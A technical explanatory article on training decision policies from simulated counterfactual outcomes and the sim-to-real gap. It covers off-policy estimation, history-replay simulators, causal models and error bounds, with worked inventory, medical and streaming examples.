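# Training decision policies on simulated counterfactual outcomes, and the sim-to-real gap

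## What is a simulated counterfactual outcome, and why train on one?

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. For example, a policy can determine how much stock a shop orders, which film a program recommends next, or how much torque a robot applies at a joint. Engineers often obtain policies by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward. The algorithm needs data on how well actions turn out, which can come from the real system or from a simulator, a program that estimates what the real system would do.

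A simulated outcome is a simulator's estimate of the result of an action. It becomes a label when someone trains a model to predict it or act on it. Many of the actions fed to a simulator were never taken, so the simulator is estimating a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened in a given situation under a different action. The practice is older than these terms. *Reticulating Splines*, a lecture post on control theory, traces it to 1962, when Arthur Bryson worked out how to improve a sequence of control decisions by simulating the system, working backwards through the simulation to find how much each decision had affected the objective, and adjusting the decisions accordingly.

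### What a log leaves out

Most organisations that make repeated decisions already have logged data on situations, actions and outcomes under whatever policy was running at the time. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes the limitation of this data in standard notation. If *m* actions are possible in a situation, there are *m* potential rewards, Y(1) to Y(*m*). The system takes one action *a* and logs Y(*a*), and the other *m* − 1 rewards stay unknown. More logging does not recover them, because a visitor who saw one advertisement at noon on Tuesday cannot also have seen a different one in its place.

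Comparing outcomes across situations can be badly misleading when the choice of action depended on the situation. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) retells a medical example with two groups of 350 kidney-stone patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. However, doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who do better anyway. Surgery had the higher success rate both among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% to 69%). A hospital that moved everybody to the less invasive procedure because of the overall figures would have had a success rate below the 83% it expected.

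### Trying, inferring or simulating

The most direct remedy is to try the alternatives live. In a randomised deployment trial, an experimenter randomly assigns users, products or sessions to competing policies, so a factor like stone size can't influence which policy each one gets. This is the most trustworthy remedy, but it also takes the most resources. Bottou and colleagues, who worked on Bing's ad placement system, report that a trial needs a complete implementation of the proposed change, typically runs for a couple of months, and competes with other trials for limited traffic. Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*, add that a poor policy worsens real users' experience during the test. The problem is worse for reinforcement learning, because the algorithm has to try many partially trained policies before it arrives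 at a good one. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out treating patients with a partially trained policy.

A cheaper remedy is to infer the value of the alternatives from the log. Here it matters who produced the data. On-policy data come from the policy under study; off-policy data come from some other policy, and for a new policy all existing data are off-policy. The standard correction is reweighting. Suppose that a website chose at random between two advertisements, A on 90% of visits and B on 10%, and wants to know how it would have done with B alone. It gives each B visit a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, gives each A visit a weight of zero, and averages over all visits. In general, with $\pi_0$ for the logging policy, $\pi$ for the new one, and $x_i$, $a_i$ and $y_i$ for the situation, action and reward in record *i*, the estimate is

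$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

The estimate is correct on average when the logging policy chose at random and gave every relevant action some chance. In the website example, however, the estimate uses only a tenth of the visits, and the logs can't provide one for an advertisement C that the site never showed. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) states more generally that the estimate becomes noisy and may become biased when the new policy differs a lot from the logging policy.

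Sequences of decisions make this harder. If the old policy would agree with the new one half the time at each step, they would agree on all twenty steps of a run about once in a million runs. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that this problem can be avoided when the system follows the same rules at every step and its next state depends only on the present state and action. When the rules change over time, they find that logs can be used to evaluate only policies close to the one that produced them. The method is still useful within such limits. For instance, *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) applies it to software tutors, learning how hard the next exercise should be from past records, without live or simulated students.

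Simulation doesn't require past decisions to have been randomized, but it does require knowledge of how the system works. In the simplest case, an analyst replays old data through a changed system. Bottou and colleagues state that the analyst must then know every functional relationship along every causal path from the changed part to the measured result. Reweighting doesn't require this knowledge, but a simulator can estimate the outcome of an action that appears in no log, and can do so as often as anyone likes. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time. Stavinova and colleagues place simulators between evaluation on logs and live experiments, as a compromise. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of simulator training in robotics and driving as a sign of how weak learning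 from logs still is. If it worked well, they argue, much of the effort of building detailed simulators by hand would be unnecessary.

Logs and simulators are both subject to distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was fitted to and those in which it is used. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives a small example. A retailer keeps ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles. Four customers in Los Angeles place orders, which ship across the country and leave six units in New York. Under a proposed policy that puts five units in each city, the same four orders ship locally, leaving five units in New York and one in Los Angeles. The old log contains no day that began with stock in Los Angeles, but the new policy would routinely produce such days. This shift arises whenever a policy improves on the logged decisions, because it must make different ones.

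The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy or prediction performs in the simulator and in the real system. If $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ are the expected total rewards of policy $\pi$ in each, its gap is $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for differences between the two environments, such as wrong friction or missing camera noise. The distinction is useful because a policy that works despite such differences can transfer well from a visibly wrong simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact copy of reality neither achievable nor necessary.

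### Kinds of simulator

The oldest simulators consist of equations or rules that people wrote. A robotics simulator models mass, joints, friction and contact, and calculates motion in small time steps. Its builders simplify these models to make them run faster. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most robot simulators assume perfectly rigid bodies, and many reduce contact between objects to a few points. Simulators rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage lowers the torque that a real motor can deliver. Some quantities, such as friction, are hard to measure, so engineers often vary them at random during training, a method called domain randomisation.

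A history-replay simulator separates exogenous variables, which the policy's actions do not affect, from endogenous variables, which they do. It replays the recorded exogenous events and recomputes the endogenous variables under the new actions. In the notation of *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022), the record is a trace $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_T$, and for any state *s* and action *a* the simulator computes the next state $f(s,a,\xi_t)$ and the reward $r(s,a,\xi_t)$. This design suits stock ordering. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) use a simulator that takes customer demand, prices, purchase costs and suppliers' delivery times from the record, and computes stock levels, open orders and arriving goods from the policy's orders. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) used the same idea to train an ordering policy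 that went into live use. Much of the appeal is that the simulation uses real demand, including holidays and odd spikes, so nobody has to invent it.

When nobody can write down the rules of a system, a simulator can be learned from data. A learned simulator, or world model, predicts the next state or observation. The idea goes back at least to Dyna, a 1991 algorithm that Levine and colleagues cite as the classic case. Dyna learns a model of the system and uses the model's predictions as extra, synthetic experience. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* uses a learned simulator for the step in which a retailer decides which warehouse serves which order. The retailer's own software could compute these decisions, but it is too slow and costly for the billions of simulated runs that training needs, so the paper uses a neural network trained on past records instead. The drawback is that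 distribution shift now affects the simulator as well as the policy, because those records were generated under the old policy.

Real simulators often mix these designs. Wang and colleagues, for example, use a simulator that replays recorded demand but relies on learned approximations for some of the orders' effects.

### A shop that sold out

A single day's order at a shop is enough to show what a simulated outcome contains. The shop buys an item at 3 and sells it at 5, and anything unsold at closing time is worthless. Demand that day was 12. The shop had ordered 10, sold all of them and earned 50 − 30 = 20. For an order of *q* units and demand *D*, profit is

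$$5\min(D,q)-3q.$$

A history-replay simulator keeps the demand of 12, which the order did not influence, and recomputes the sales. It returns 60 − 36 = 24 for ordering 12 and 60 − 42 = 18 for ordering 14. A policy trained on these labels would learn to order 12 on days like this one.

The difficulty is that the shop never saw a demand of 12. Its till recorded 10 sales, and an empty shelf is consistent with any demand of 10 or more. Statisticians call such data censored. Before the simulator can run, somebody has to supply an estimate of demand, and the labels depend on it:

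| Estimated demand | Profit if the shop orders 10 | Orders 12 | Orders 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (sales taken as demand) | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 12 | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| 15 | 20 | 24 | 28 |

Each row matches the log, since ordering 10 earns 20 in all of them. The rows differ only in the outcomes they give for orders the shop did not place, and the best order is different in each. The simulator's arithmetic is correct in every row. Wang and colleagues face the same problem at scale. Their simulator replays "unconstrained demand", meaning demand unaffected by past stock levels, which can only be estimated for a product that sold out.

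More data of the same sort may not help. Each missing unit costs this shop 2 in lost profit and each surplus unit costs it 3. By a textbook result, the best regular order is therefore the one that covers demand on 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, of days. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) gives the exact condition for finding that order from sales records. For this shop, the largest order in the log must have left stock over on at least 40% of days, unless the shop could not order more than that anyway. If the condition fails, even an infinite log would not determine the best order.

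Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated the worst-case regret of a standard method for censored data, meaning its extra cost compared with the best possible order under the least favourable pattern of demand. With 50 past observations, replacing one with a day on which the shop deliberately ordered enough to see all the demand cut this regret by about 23.5%. Replacing five cut it by about 61%. These are worst-case calculations, not results from shops, but they suggest that a few well-chosen live trials can improve the demand data on which many simulated outcomes depend.

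### Training, choosing and justifying release

Simulated outcomes can be used in place of real data to train a policy, to choose between finished policies, or to support the claim that a policy is good and safe enough to deploy. Success for one of these purposes is weak evidence of success for the others.

Training is the use that tolerates the most simulator error, because the labels only have to push the policy towards better actions, and the resulting policy can still be tested on the real system. Crude simulators are sometimes enough. *Reticulating Splines* mentions work on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion worked as well as a more accurate one, and it says that nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be. Wang and colleagues used a simulator that departed measurably from the real supply chain, yet a forecasting model trained on its output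 had lower average error on live outcomes than the same model trained on historical records. They conclude that fidelity, the closeness of a simulator's outputs to the real system's on a stated measure, is an incomplete guide to the simulator's value as a source of training data. However, their ordering policies were fixed throughout, so the result does not show whether a retailer could have used the simulator to pick the better of two policies.

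Choosing between policies is harder partly because, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn, a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. Suppose a manager uses one simulator both to train a new policy and to compare it with an old rule of thumb. The comparison is biased toward the new policy, because only the new policy had the chance to fit the simulator's inaccuracies.

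A release decision depends on the size of the benefit as well as the ranking. In the shop example, with demand of 12, suppose that any order above 10 needs a second delivery at a charge of 2, which the simulator omits. The true profits for ordering 12 and 14 are then 22 and 16, against simulated profits of 24 and 18. Ordering 12 is still best, so the labels train the right action and rank the options correctly. But if the owner has decided to change the order only for a gain of at least 3 a day, the omission leads to the wrong release decision, because the simulated gain is 4 and the true gain is 2.

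Evidence that a simulator is adequate for testing a finished policy also does not show that it is adequate for training one. An engineer may show that a finished policy behaves the same way in the simulator and in the real system across a fixed set of situations, and that may be a good reason to release the policy in those situations. But a training algorithm run in the same simulator will try actions and reach states that the check did not cover.

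## When does a simulator give the right counterfactual?

The shop's simulated profits were correct whenever its demand estimate was correct, because orders did not affect demand and the owner knew how to calculate profit from orders and demand. In larger systems that meet the same two conditions, a simulator can estimate the value of any policy from records made under a different one.

### Replaying exogenous history

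Replay uses the recorded exogenous events $\xi_t$ to compute each reward $r_t=r(x_t,a_t,\xi_t)$ and new state $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t,\xi_t)$, where $x_t$ is only the endogenous part of the state. The policy chooses $a_t$ from $x_t$ and the events so far.

*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* assumes that the designer knows *f* and *r*, and that actions have no influence on the distribution of the exogenous events. That distribution is then the only unknown. Given a trace $\xi$, the total reward of policy $\pi$ is a matter of calculation. Call it $G(\pi,\xi)$. The value of the policy is the average of *G* over all the traces that might occur, and *N* independently recorded traces give the estimate

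$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}G(\pi,\xi^{i}).$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any policy fixed in advance. The old policy was running when the traces were made but didn't influence them, so they represent the new policy's future as well as the old one's. The estimate needs no reweighting, and it stays unbiased even if the old policy never took the new policy's actions.

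Suppose that the shop's goods now keep overnight, and that demand was 6 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. The old policy ordered 10 each day, sold 15 units and made 75 − 60 = 15, with 5 units left over. Replaying a policy that orders 8 each day gives sales of 6 on Monday, 2 units carried over, and sales of 9 on Tuesday. It makes 75 − 48 = 27, with 1 unit left over. However, if the designer values leftover stock at its cost of 3 per unit, both policies make 30. *Deep Inventory Management* notes that if the simulator discards the final stock, the policy learns to buy less.

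Training adds a complication, because the algorithm chooses a policy after looking at the traces, and among a million candidates some will do well on those traces by luck. *Deep Inventory Management* puts a limit on the luck. Take a finite set $\Theta$ of candidate policies, *n* products, *T* periods, and rewards between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ in each period. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in the set satisfies

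$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,T\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\Theta|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability of a large error for each policy, then sums these probabilities over all the policies. With 100,000 products, a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, the error is at most 0.94% of the largest possible spread in total reward. With a trillion policies, it is at most 1.25%. The data requirement therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, as in supervised learning. In a general reinforcement learning problem with two actions, it can be as large as $\min(|\Theta|, 2^T)$.

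The theorem assumes that the products' histories are independent, that the policy for each product uses only that product's history, and that the log is complete. Independence is doubtful in practice. A heatwave changes demand for thousands of products at once, so 100,000 real products carry less information than the formula implies.

The log is also incomplete whenever a product sells out. *Deep Inventory Management* fills this gap with web traffic. If 5% of a product's page views normally lead to a sale, and 200 people view the page while the product is out of stock, the correction adds 10 units to recorded demand. This assumes that those views would have led to sales at the usual rate. The assumption could fail if, for example, one customer checks the page every morning.

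A second theorem covers such imputed data. It replaces the square root in the bound with $\epsilon+\sqrt{\cdots}$, where $\epsilon$ measures the average distance between the forecast distribution of the missing data and the true one. Adding products reduces the square root but doesn't change $\epsilon$. With the numbers above and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the bound rises from 0.94% to 5.94%.

Deliveries have a similar gap. In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024) model a supplier that has $U_t$ units available and ships the smaller of $U_t$ and the order, possibly in several shipments over the following weeks. If a retailer orders 100 units and receives 75, the supplier had 75. If the retailer receives all 100, the supplier had at least 100, but the log doesn't show how many more, so a replay can't determine how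 much of an order for 150 would have arrived. They therefore trained a model to generate arrivals and added it to the replay. They still treat the supplier's stock and shipping pattern as exogenous, which is plausible for a small customer, but a large retailer's orders could change how much the supplier produces.

### When the action changes the trace

Video streaming shows what happens when a supposedly exogenous record depends on the action. A player downloads a film in short chunks, and before each one an adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses the picture quality, which determines the file size. To test a new algorithm, researchers commonly replay the throughput, or download speed, that earlier viewers got. If $b_t$ is the number of seconds of video waiting in the buffer, $s_t$ the size of the next chunk, $c_t$ the recorded throughput and *L* the length of a chunk in seconds, the simulator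 computes

$$b_{t+1}=\max(0,\;b_t-s_t/c_t)+L.$$

The error comes from $c_t$. Internet connections start slowly and speed up, so small files often finish before the connection reaches full speed. As a simplified example, suppose a line can carry 10 megabits per second but each download loses half a second at the start. A 5-megabit chunk takes 1 second, for a measured throughput of 5 megabits per second. A 20-megabit chunk takes 2.5 seconds, for a throughput of 8. If the old algorithm chose the small chunk, the replay applies the measured 5 megabits per second to the large one too and predicts a download of 4 seconds. The simulator is therefore biased against algorithms that choose higher quality than the one that made the log.

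In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) found this kind of bias in more than ten months of data from Puffer, a public streaming service that randomly assigns algorithms to viewing sessions. Random assignment should give every algorithm the same mix of connections, but measured throughput differed clearly between two of the algorithms. When the researchers replayed one algorithm's sessions to simulate the other, the predicted buffer levels were closer to those of the original algorithm than to those of the one being simulated.

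Their remedy, also called CausalSim, treats the network's underlying condition $u_t$ as exogenous instead of the throughput:

$$m_t=F_{\text{trace}}(a_t,u_t),\qquad o_{t+1}=F_{\text{system}}(o_t,m_t,a_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is the measured throughput and $o_t$ is the player's state. Nobody observes $u_t$, and the log contains only one measurement for each moment, under the action taken. Random assignment provides the missing information, because it implies that $u_t$ has the same distribution under every algorithm.

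In the simplest case, throughput is the product of a factor for chunk size and a factor for the connection. Suppose one algorithm always picks small chunks and averages 4 megabits per second, while another always picks large chunks and averages 6. The two groups have the same connections on average, so the factor for large chunks must be 1.5 times the factor for small ones. A small chunk that arrived at 5 megabits per second would therefore have arrived at 7.5 if it had been large. A single ratio is often too crude, because it can vary with the connection. With the half-second delay, the ratio between large and small chunks is 1.6 on a 10-megabit line but only 1.14 on a 2-megabit line. Alomar and colleagues prove that recovery is also possible when the pattern is a sum of *r* such products, if each step yields at least *r* measurements, the trial includes at least *r* sufficiently different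 algorithms for every available action, and the measurements under each action determine the hidden factors.

The exact calculation was brittle, so the working version uses neural networks and lacks the guarantee. One network estimates $u_t$ from the action and the throughput. A second network predicts from this estimate which algorithm was running, and training adjusts the first network so that this prediction fails. A third network predicts the player's next state from the estimate and the new action.

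To test CausalSim, Alomar and colleagues left one algorithm out of the training data and simulated it on sessions that had used the others. They measured error as the earth mover distance, which is the area between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real buffer levels. CausalSim's average error was 53% lower than that of a simulator using the buffer equation above, and 61% lower than that of a neural network trained on the logs with no correction for the algorithm's influence. The uncorrected network did slightly better than CausalSim in about 30% of cases, mostly when the old and new algorithms made similar choices. CausalSim also ranked two closely matched algorithms in the wrong order. A live test on Puffer later supported its prediction that retuning one of the two would reduce stalling.

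These comparisons use distributions over many sessions, because nobody can watch the same session twice under identical conditions. Individual outcomes can be checked only in an artificial environment, where CausalSim's average percentage error was about 5%, compared with about 10% for each baseline.

For some systems, replay without a correction makes no sense. If a log records how long a job took on one server, replaying that time on another means assuming that all servers are equally fast. In a synthetic test with eight servers of different speeds, CausalSim's median error in processing time was 24.4%, compared with 124.3% for the uncorrected network. But CausalSim still needs a hidden condition that the action does not affect. Alomar and colleagues rule out using it for network routing, because a new route would change the conditions that the method holds fixed.

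### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes explicit what replay and CausalSim hold fixed. It writes each variable as a deterministic function of its causes and a noise term. For a system that changes over time, the next state is

$$S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t,U_t),$$

where $U_t$ stands for everything relevant that the model leaves out of the state and the action. To find what would have happened under a different action, an analyst:

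1. infers the noise from what was observed,
2. replaces the action, and
3. runs the functions forward with the same noise.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, calls the steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction is trivial in history replay because the log already contains the noise as recorded demand, but CausalSim has to estimate the noise.

The difficulty is that different models can fit all possible experiments and still disagree about individuals. Suppose that half of patients recover under treatment A and half recover under treatment B. Patients come in two equally common types, which doctors cannot tell apart. Two worlds fit these facts:

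| Patient type | World 1, under A | World 1, under B | World 2, under A | World 2, under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | recovers | recovers | recovers | does not |
| Second half | does not | does not | does not | recovers |

A randomised trial, however large, would show about 50% recovery in both arms in either world. A patient who received A and recovered must be in the first half. With B instead, that patient would recover in World 1 but not in World 2. A patient who received A and did not recover would recover with B in World 2 but not in World 1. A simulator built for World 1 and used in World 2 would therefore get every patient's counterfactual outcome wrong, even though its average for each treatment would be correct.

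Whether this matters depends on how someone uses the labels. A policy without access to a patient's type has the same value in both worlds, so training it on average outcomes does no harm. If a blood test taken beforehand revealed the type, a policy could use it, but trial results broken down by that test would then also distinguish the two worlds. The labels mislead on questions about individuals, such as whether a doctor's choice kept a particular patient from recovering. They also mislead about how many people a change would hurt. Switching everybody from A to B hurts nobody in World 1 and half of all patients in World 2. With hindsight, the best achievable recovery rate is 50% in World 1 and 100% in World 2.

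In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove that, in general, if the logged episodes come from the model, averaging its counterfactual predictions over those episodes gives the same answer as simulating the new policy from scratch. Starting from real episodes helps when the model is imperfect. A designer may know how a system responds to actions but have a poor model of the situations in which it starts, and real episodes supply realistic ones.

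They tested this idea on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. At every step, noise hid each tile of the 10-by-10 grid with probability 0.9. The researchers gave their model the exact rules of movement and reward, so it had to learn only what the starting levels looked like. Levels it generated from scratch were often unsolvable, and policies scored very differently on them than on real levels. When the model instead inferred the level from a full 50-step episode, its estimates of the policies' values were accurate. Reweighting the logged episodes gave relative errors above 80%, because the episodes came from a policy that moved at random.

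Buesing and colleagues then trained policies on the inferred levels, a method they call counterfactually guided policy search. For each logged episode, the algorithm inferred a starting level, simulated ten new attempts at it, and adjusted the policy towards the attempts that scored well. The resulting policy beat both a policy trained on invented levels and one trained on levels inferred from the first observation alone, so the later observations helped. However, the setting was favourable because the model that inferred the levels had trained on examples paired with the true hidden level, which a real log would not contain. The researchers warn that if the inference is poor, the algorithm could attribute bad luck to the agent's actions and so overrate the alternatives.

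When the individual labels matter, the analyst needs a further assumption. With two treatments and two outcomes, a common choice is monotonicity, which means that if one treatment is at least as good as the other on average, it is at least as good for every patient. In the example above, the averages are equal, so monotonicity implies that each patient has the same outcome under both treatments. This selects World 1, although no trial can test whether that is right.

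*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) extends this assumption to more than two outcomes. In one of its examples, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The second outcome occurred. To simulate such a system, a programmer can lay the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number and see which segment it lands in. The order of the segments doesn't affect the probabilities, but it does change the counterfactual. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would have produced the third outcome, but if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have produced the fourth.

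The first answer is odd because the alternative action makes the third outcome less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome *i* occurred, the counterfactual can be a different outcome *j* only if the new action multiplies the probability of *j* by a larger factor than the probability of *i*. Here the factor is 1 for the second outcome, about 0.83 for the third and 2.5 for the fourth, so only the fourth could have replaced the second. One model that always meets this condition draws a random number $g_j$ for each outcome from a Gumbel distribution and selects the outcome with the largest value of $\log p_j+g_j$. For the counterfactual, it keeps the $g_j$ and changes the $p_j$. The model is convenient and its answers are intuitive, but it is still an assumption because other models fit the same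 data equally well.

A good assumption about the noise also can't make up for a missing variable. Oberst and Sontag built a simple simulator of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and recorded 1,000 patients under a policy that treated them well. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, fitted a model to the remaining data, and used it to train a new policy. The new policy scored higher than the old one under reweighting, ordinary simulation in the fitted model, and counterfactual simulation, but it did much worse than the old one in the original simulator.

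The counterfactuals did provide a way to find the fault. About 10% of the recorded patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. A doctor can check this prediction against each patient's chart. In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The fitted model had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops once their other vital signs are normal, because glucose problems were rare and did not show up in its inputs.

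### What a log can disprove

For most uses, a simulator only needs to get the distribution of outcomes right. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, define this standard for digital twins, by which they mean simulation models that predict how a real process responds to interventions. A twin is interventionally correct if, for essentially every starting state and sequence of actions, its outputs have the same distribution as the real outcomes would. In the two-treatment example, a simulator of either world would meet this standard in both worlds.

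Observational records alone are not enough to certify that a simulator meets even this weaker standard. Unless the people who made the log always chose a given sequence of actions, the log, however large, does not determine what that sequence would have done to everyone. This is because of confounding, where an unrecorded factor may have influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Certification becomes possible with an extra assumption, such as that the actions were randomised. History replay also assumes that the update rule is known and that the log records the exogenous events.

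Cornish and colleagues therefore try to prove twins wrong. Their method builds on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Bottou and colleagues describe 700 kidney-stone patients, half of whom had the less invasive procedure, which succeeded for 83% of them. If all 700 had had it, the success rate would have been at least 0.5 × 83% = 41.5%, if it failed for everyone else, and at most 91.5%, if it worked for everyone else. A twin that predicts 95% must be wrong, however the doctors chose who got the procedure. Passing the test is weak evidence that a twin is correct, though. A prediction of 83% would pass, but it is too optimistic because the procedure had mostly gone to the easier cases.

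The width of the interval, as a share of the full range, is the proportion of patients who did not receive the treatment in question. The interval can be narrower for a subgroup in which more patients received the treatment. If three quarters of patients with small stones had the less invasive procedure, and it succeeded for 87% of those who had it, the bounds on its success rate for the whole group would be about 65% and 90%. The interval tends to be wide for a long sequence of treatments, because few patients receive any particular sequence. Cornish and colleagues derive bounds that also take account of what happened along the way, and prove that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. For example, few patients may receive the same drug five times in a row, but this may be common among those whose blood pressure stayed low after each dose, and the interval for that group can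 be narrow.

An analyst picks a subgroup, a sequence of actions and an outcome, runs the twin many times, and tests whether the average outcome falls outside the bounds by more than sampling error could explain. If it does, users should not trust the twin for that subgroup and those actions. The test doesn't require access to the twin's code and is valid under any amount of confounding. Cornish and colleagues applied it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using intensive-care records of patients with sepsis.

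### Learning the wrong thing from correct outcomes

Training on a simulator that gets every counterfactual right can still produce a bad policy if the training procedure uses the wrong counterfactuals. The shop in the earlier example buys at 3, sells at 5 and throws away what it doesn't sell. Demand is now either 0 or 20, with equal probability, and the owner must order before finding out which.

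With recorded demand, a simulator can work out the best order for each past day. It is 0 on the days without demand and 20 on the others. Suppose that an engineer uses these orders as labels and trains a model to predict them with the smallest squared error. Nothing known in the morning helps to tell the days apart, so the model learns the average, 10. On half the days this order loses 30, and on the other half it earns 50 − 30 = 20, for an average loss of 5. Ordering nothing loses nothing. In fact, the expected profit from ordering *q* units, up to 20, is

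$$\tfrac12(5q-3q)+\tfrac12(-3q)=-\tfrac12 q,$$

so ordering nothing is the best available policy.

Every label in this example was correct for its day, but averaging the best actions for each day was a mistake. The owner needed to pick the action with the highest average profit across days. *Deep Inventory Management* makes this criticism of earlier work that trained a network to copy orders chosen with knowledge of the future. Its method instead runs the policy through the replayed history and uses calculus to find how each policy parameter affects total profit, so the training accounts for uncertainty about demand.

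Predicting the most common label would not solve the problem either. In a sailing example from *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, a sailor chooses between two routes before knowing the wind. With an east wind, which has probability 0.49, the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. With a west wind, they take 50 and 51. The first route is better in hindsight 51% of the time, so a model that predicts the more frequent winner would choose it. But its average time is 74.5, compared with 26.5 for the second route.

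The method in that paper uses hindsight more carefully. It scores each action available now by adding the immediate reward to the best total that could follow if the future were known, and averages this score over many recorded futures. The shop's one-day problem has no later decisions, so the score is the expected profit, and the method correctly orders nothing. When there are later decisions, the score is too optimistic because it assumes they will be made with knowledge nobody will have. This optimism is harmless if it raises the scores of all actions equally. "Hindsight bias" is the paper's term for the difference in optimism between the chosen action and the truly best one.

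Suppose the owner must decide today whether to pay 5 to rent a stall for tomorrow, when demand will again be 0 or 20. An owner who knew demand in advance would earn 40 from the stall half the time, or 20 on average, so the method scores renting at 20 − 5 = 15 and not renting at 0. It rents the stall. The next morning demand is still unknown, so the method orders nothing and loses 5. If the owner faced this choice every day, the method would lose 5 every day. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* proves that there are problems in which the method's loss grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

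In many resource problems, though, the bias is small. For a version of bin packing in which items of random sizes arrive one at a time, the paper proves that the total loss stays below a constant, however long the problem runs. It also tests the method on a problem this guarantee doesn't cover, assigning virtual machines to 80 physical servers, using recorded requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The best version kept 4.33 fewer servers active on average than a widely used rule of thumb, close to the upper limit of 4.96 calculated with full knowledge of the future. Several standard reinforcement learning methods did slightly worse than the rule of thumb on the same requests. They had access to the same correct counterfactuals, but they had to learn by trial and error from rewards that depended heavily on which requests arrived.

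## How does a small simulator error become a bad policy?

Real simulators are slightly wrong almost everywhere. If a simulator errs by about 1% on each step, the policy that performs best in it can be far more than 1% worse than the truly best policy. Errors accumulate over a long run, a new policy can spend most of its time where the simulator is least accurate, and training favours policies that perform better in the simulator than they would in reality.

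### Errors that accumulate

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by $g^t$, where the discount factor *g* is between 0 and 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most $1+g+g^2+\dots=1/(1-g)$, which is 10 for *g* = 0.9 and 100 for *g* = 0.99. This limit is also roughly the number of future steps that matter, called the effective horizon.

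The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the distance between a policy's simulated value $\hat V$ and its real value *V*. Let $e_R$ be the simulator's largest error in expected reward for any state and action. Let $e_P$ be its largest error in transitions, measured as total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the simulated distribution of next states into the real one. For every policy and starting state,

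$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{e_R}{1-g}+\frac{g\,e_P}{(1-g)^2}.$$

To derive it, start from the fact that a state's value is the immediate reward plus *g* times the average value of the next state. Write *R* and *P* for the real rewards and transitions under the policy, and $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ for the simulated ones. Adding and subtracting the average of $\hat V$ under the real transitions gives

$$V-\hat V=(R-\hat R)+g\,\mathbb E_P[V-\hat V]+g\left(\mathbb E_P[\hat V]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\hat V]\right).$$

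The first term is at most $e_R$. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state, the second term is at most $g\Delta$. In the last term, the simulator has misplaced at most a share $e_P$ of the probability, and at worst it has confused a state worth nothing with one worth $1/(1-g)$. So

$$\Delta\le e_R+g\Delta+\frac{g\,e_P}{1-g},$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

A reward error affects only the step on which it occurs, so its total effect grows in proportion to the horizon. A transition error puts the simulation in the wrong state for every later step, so its effect can grow with the square of the horizon. With a discount factor *g* of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 changes the value by at most 1 out of a possible 100, while a transition error of 0.01 changes it by at most 99.

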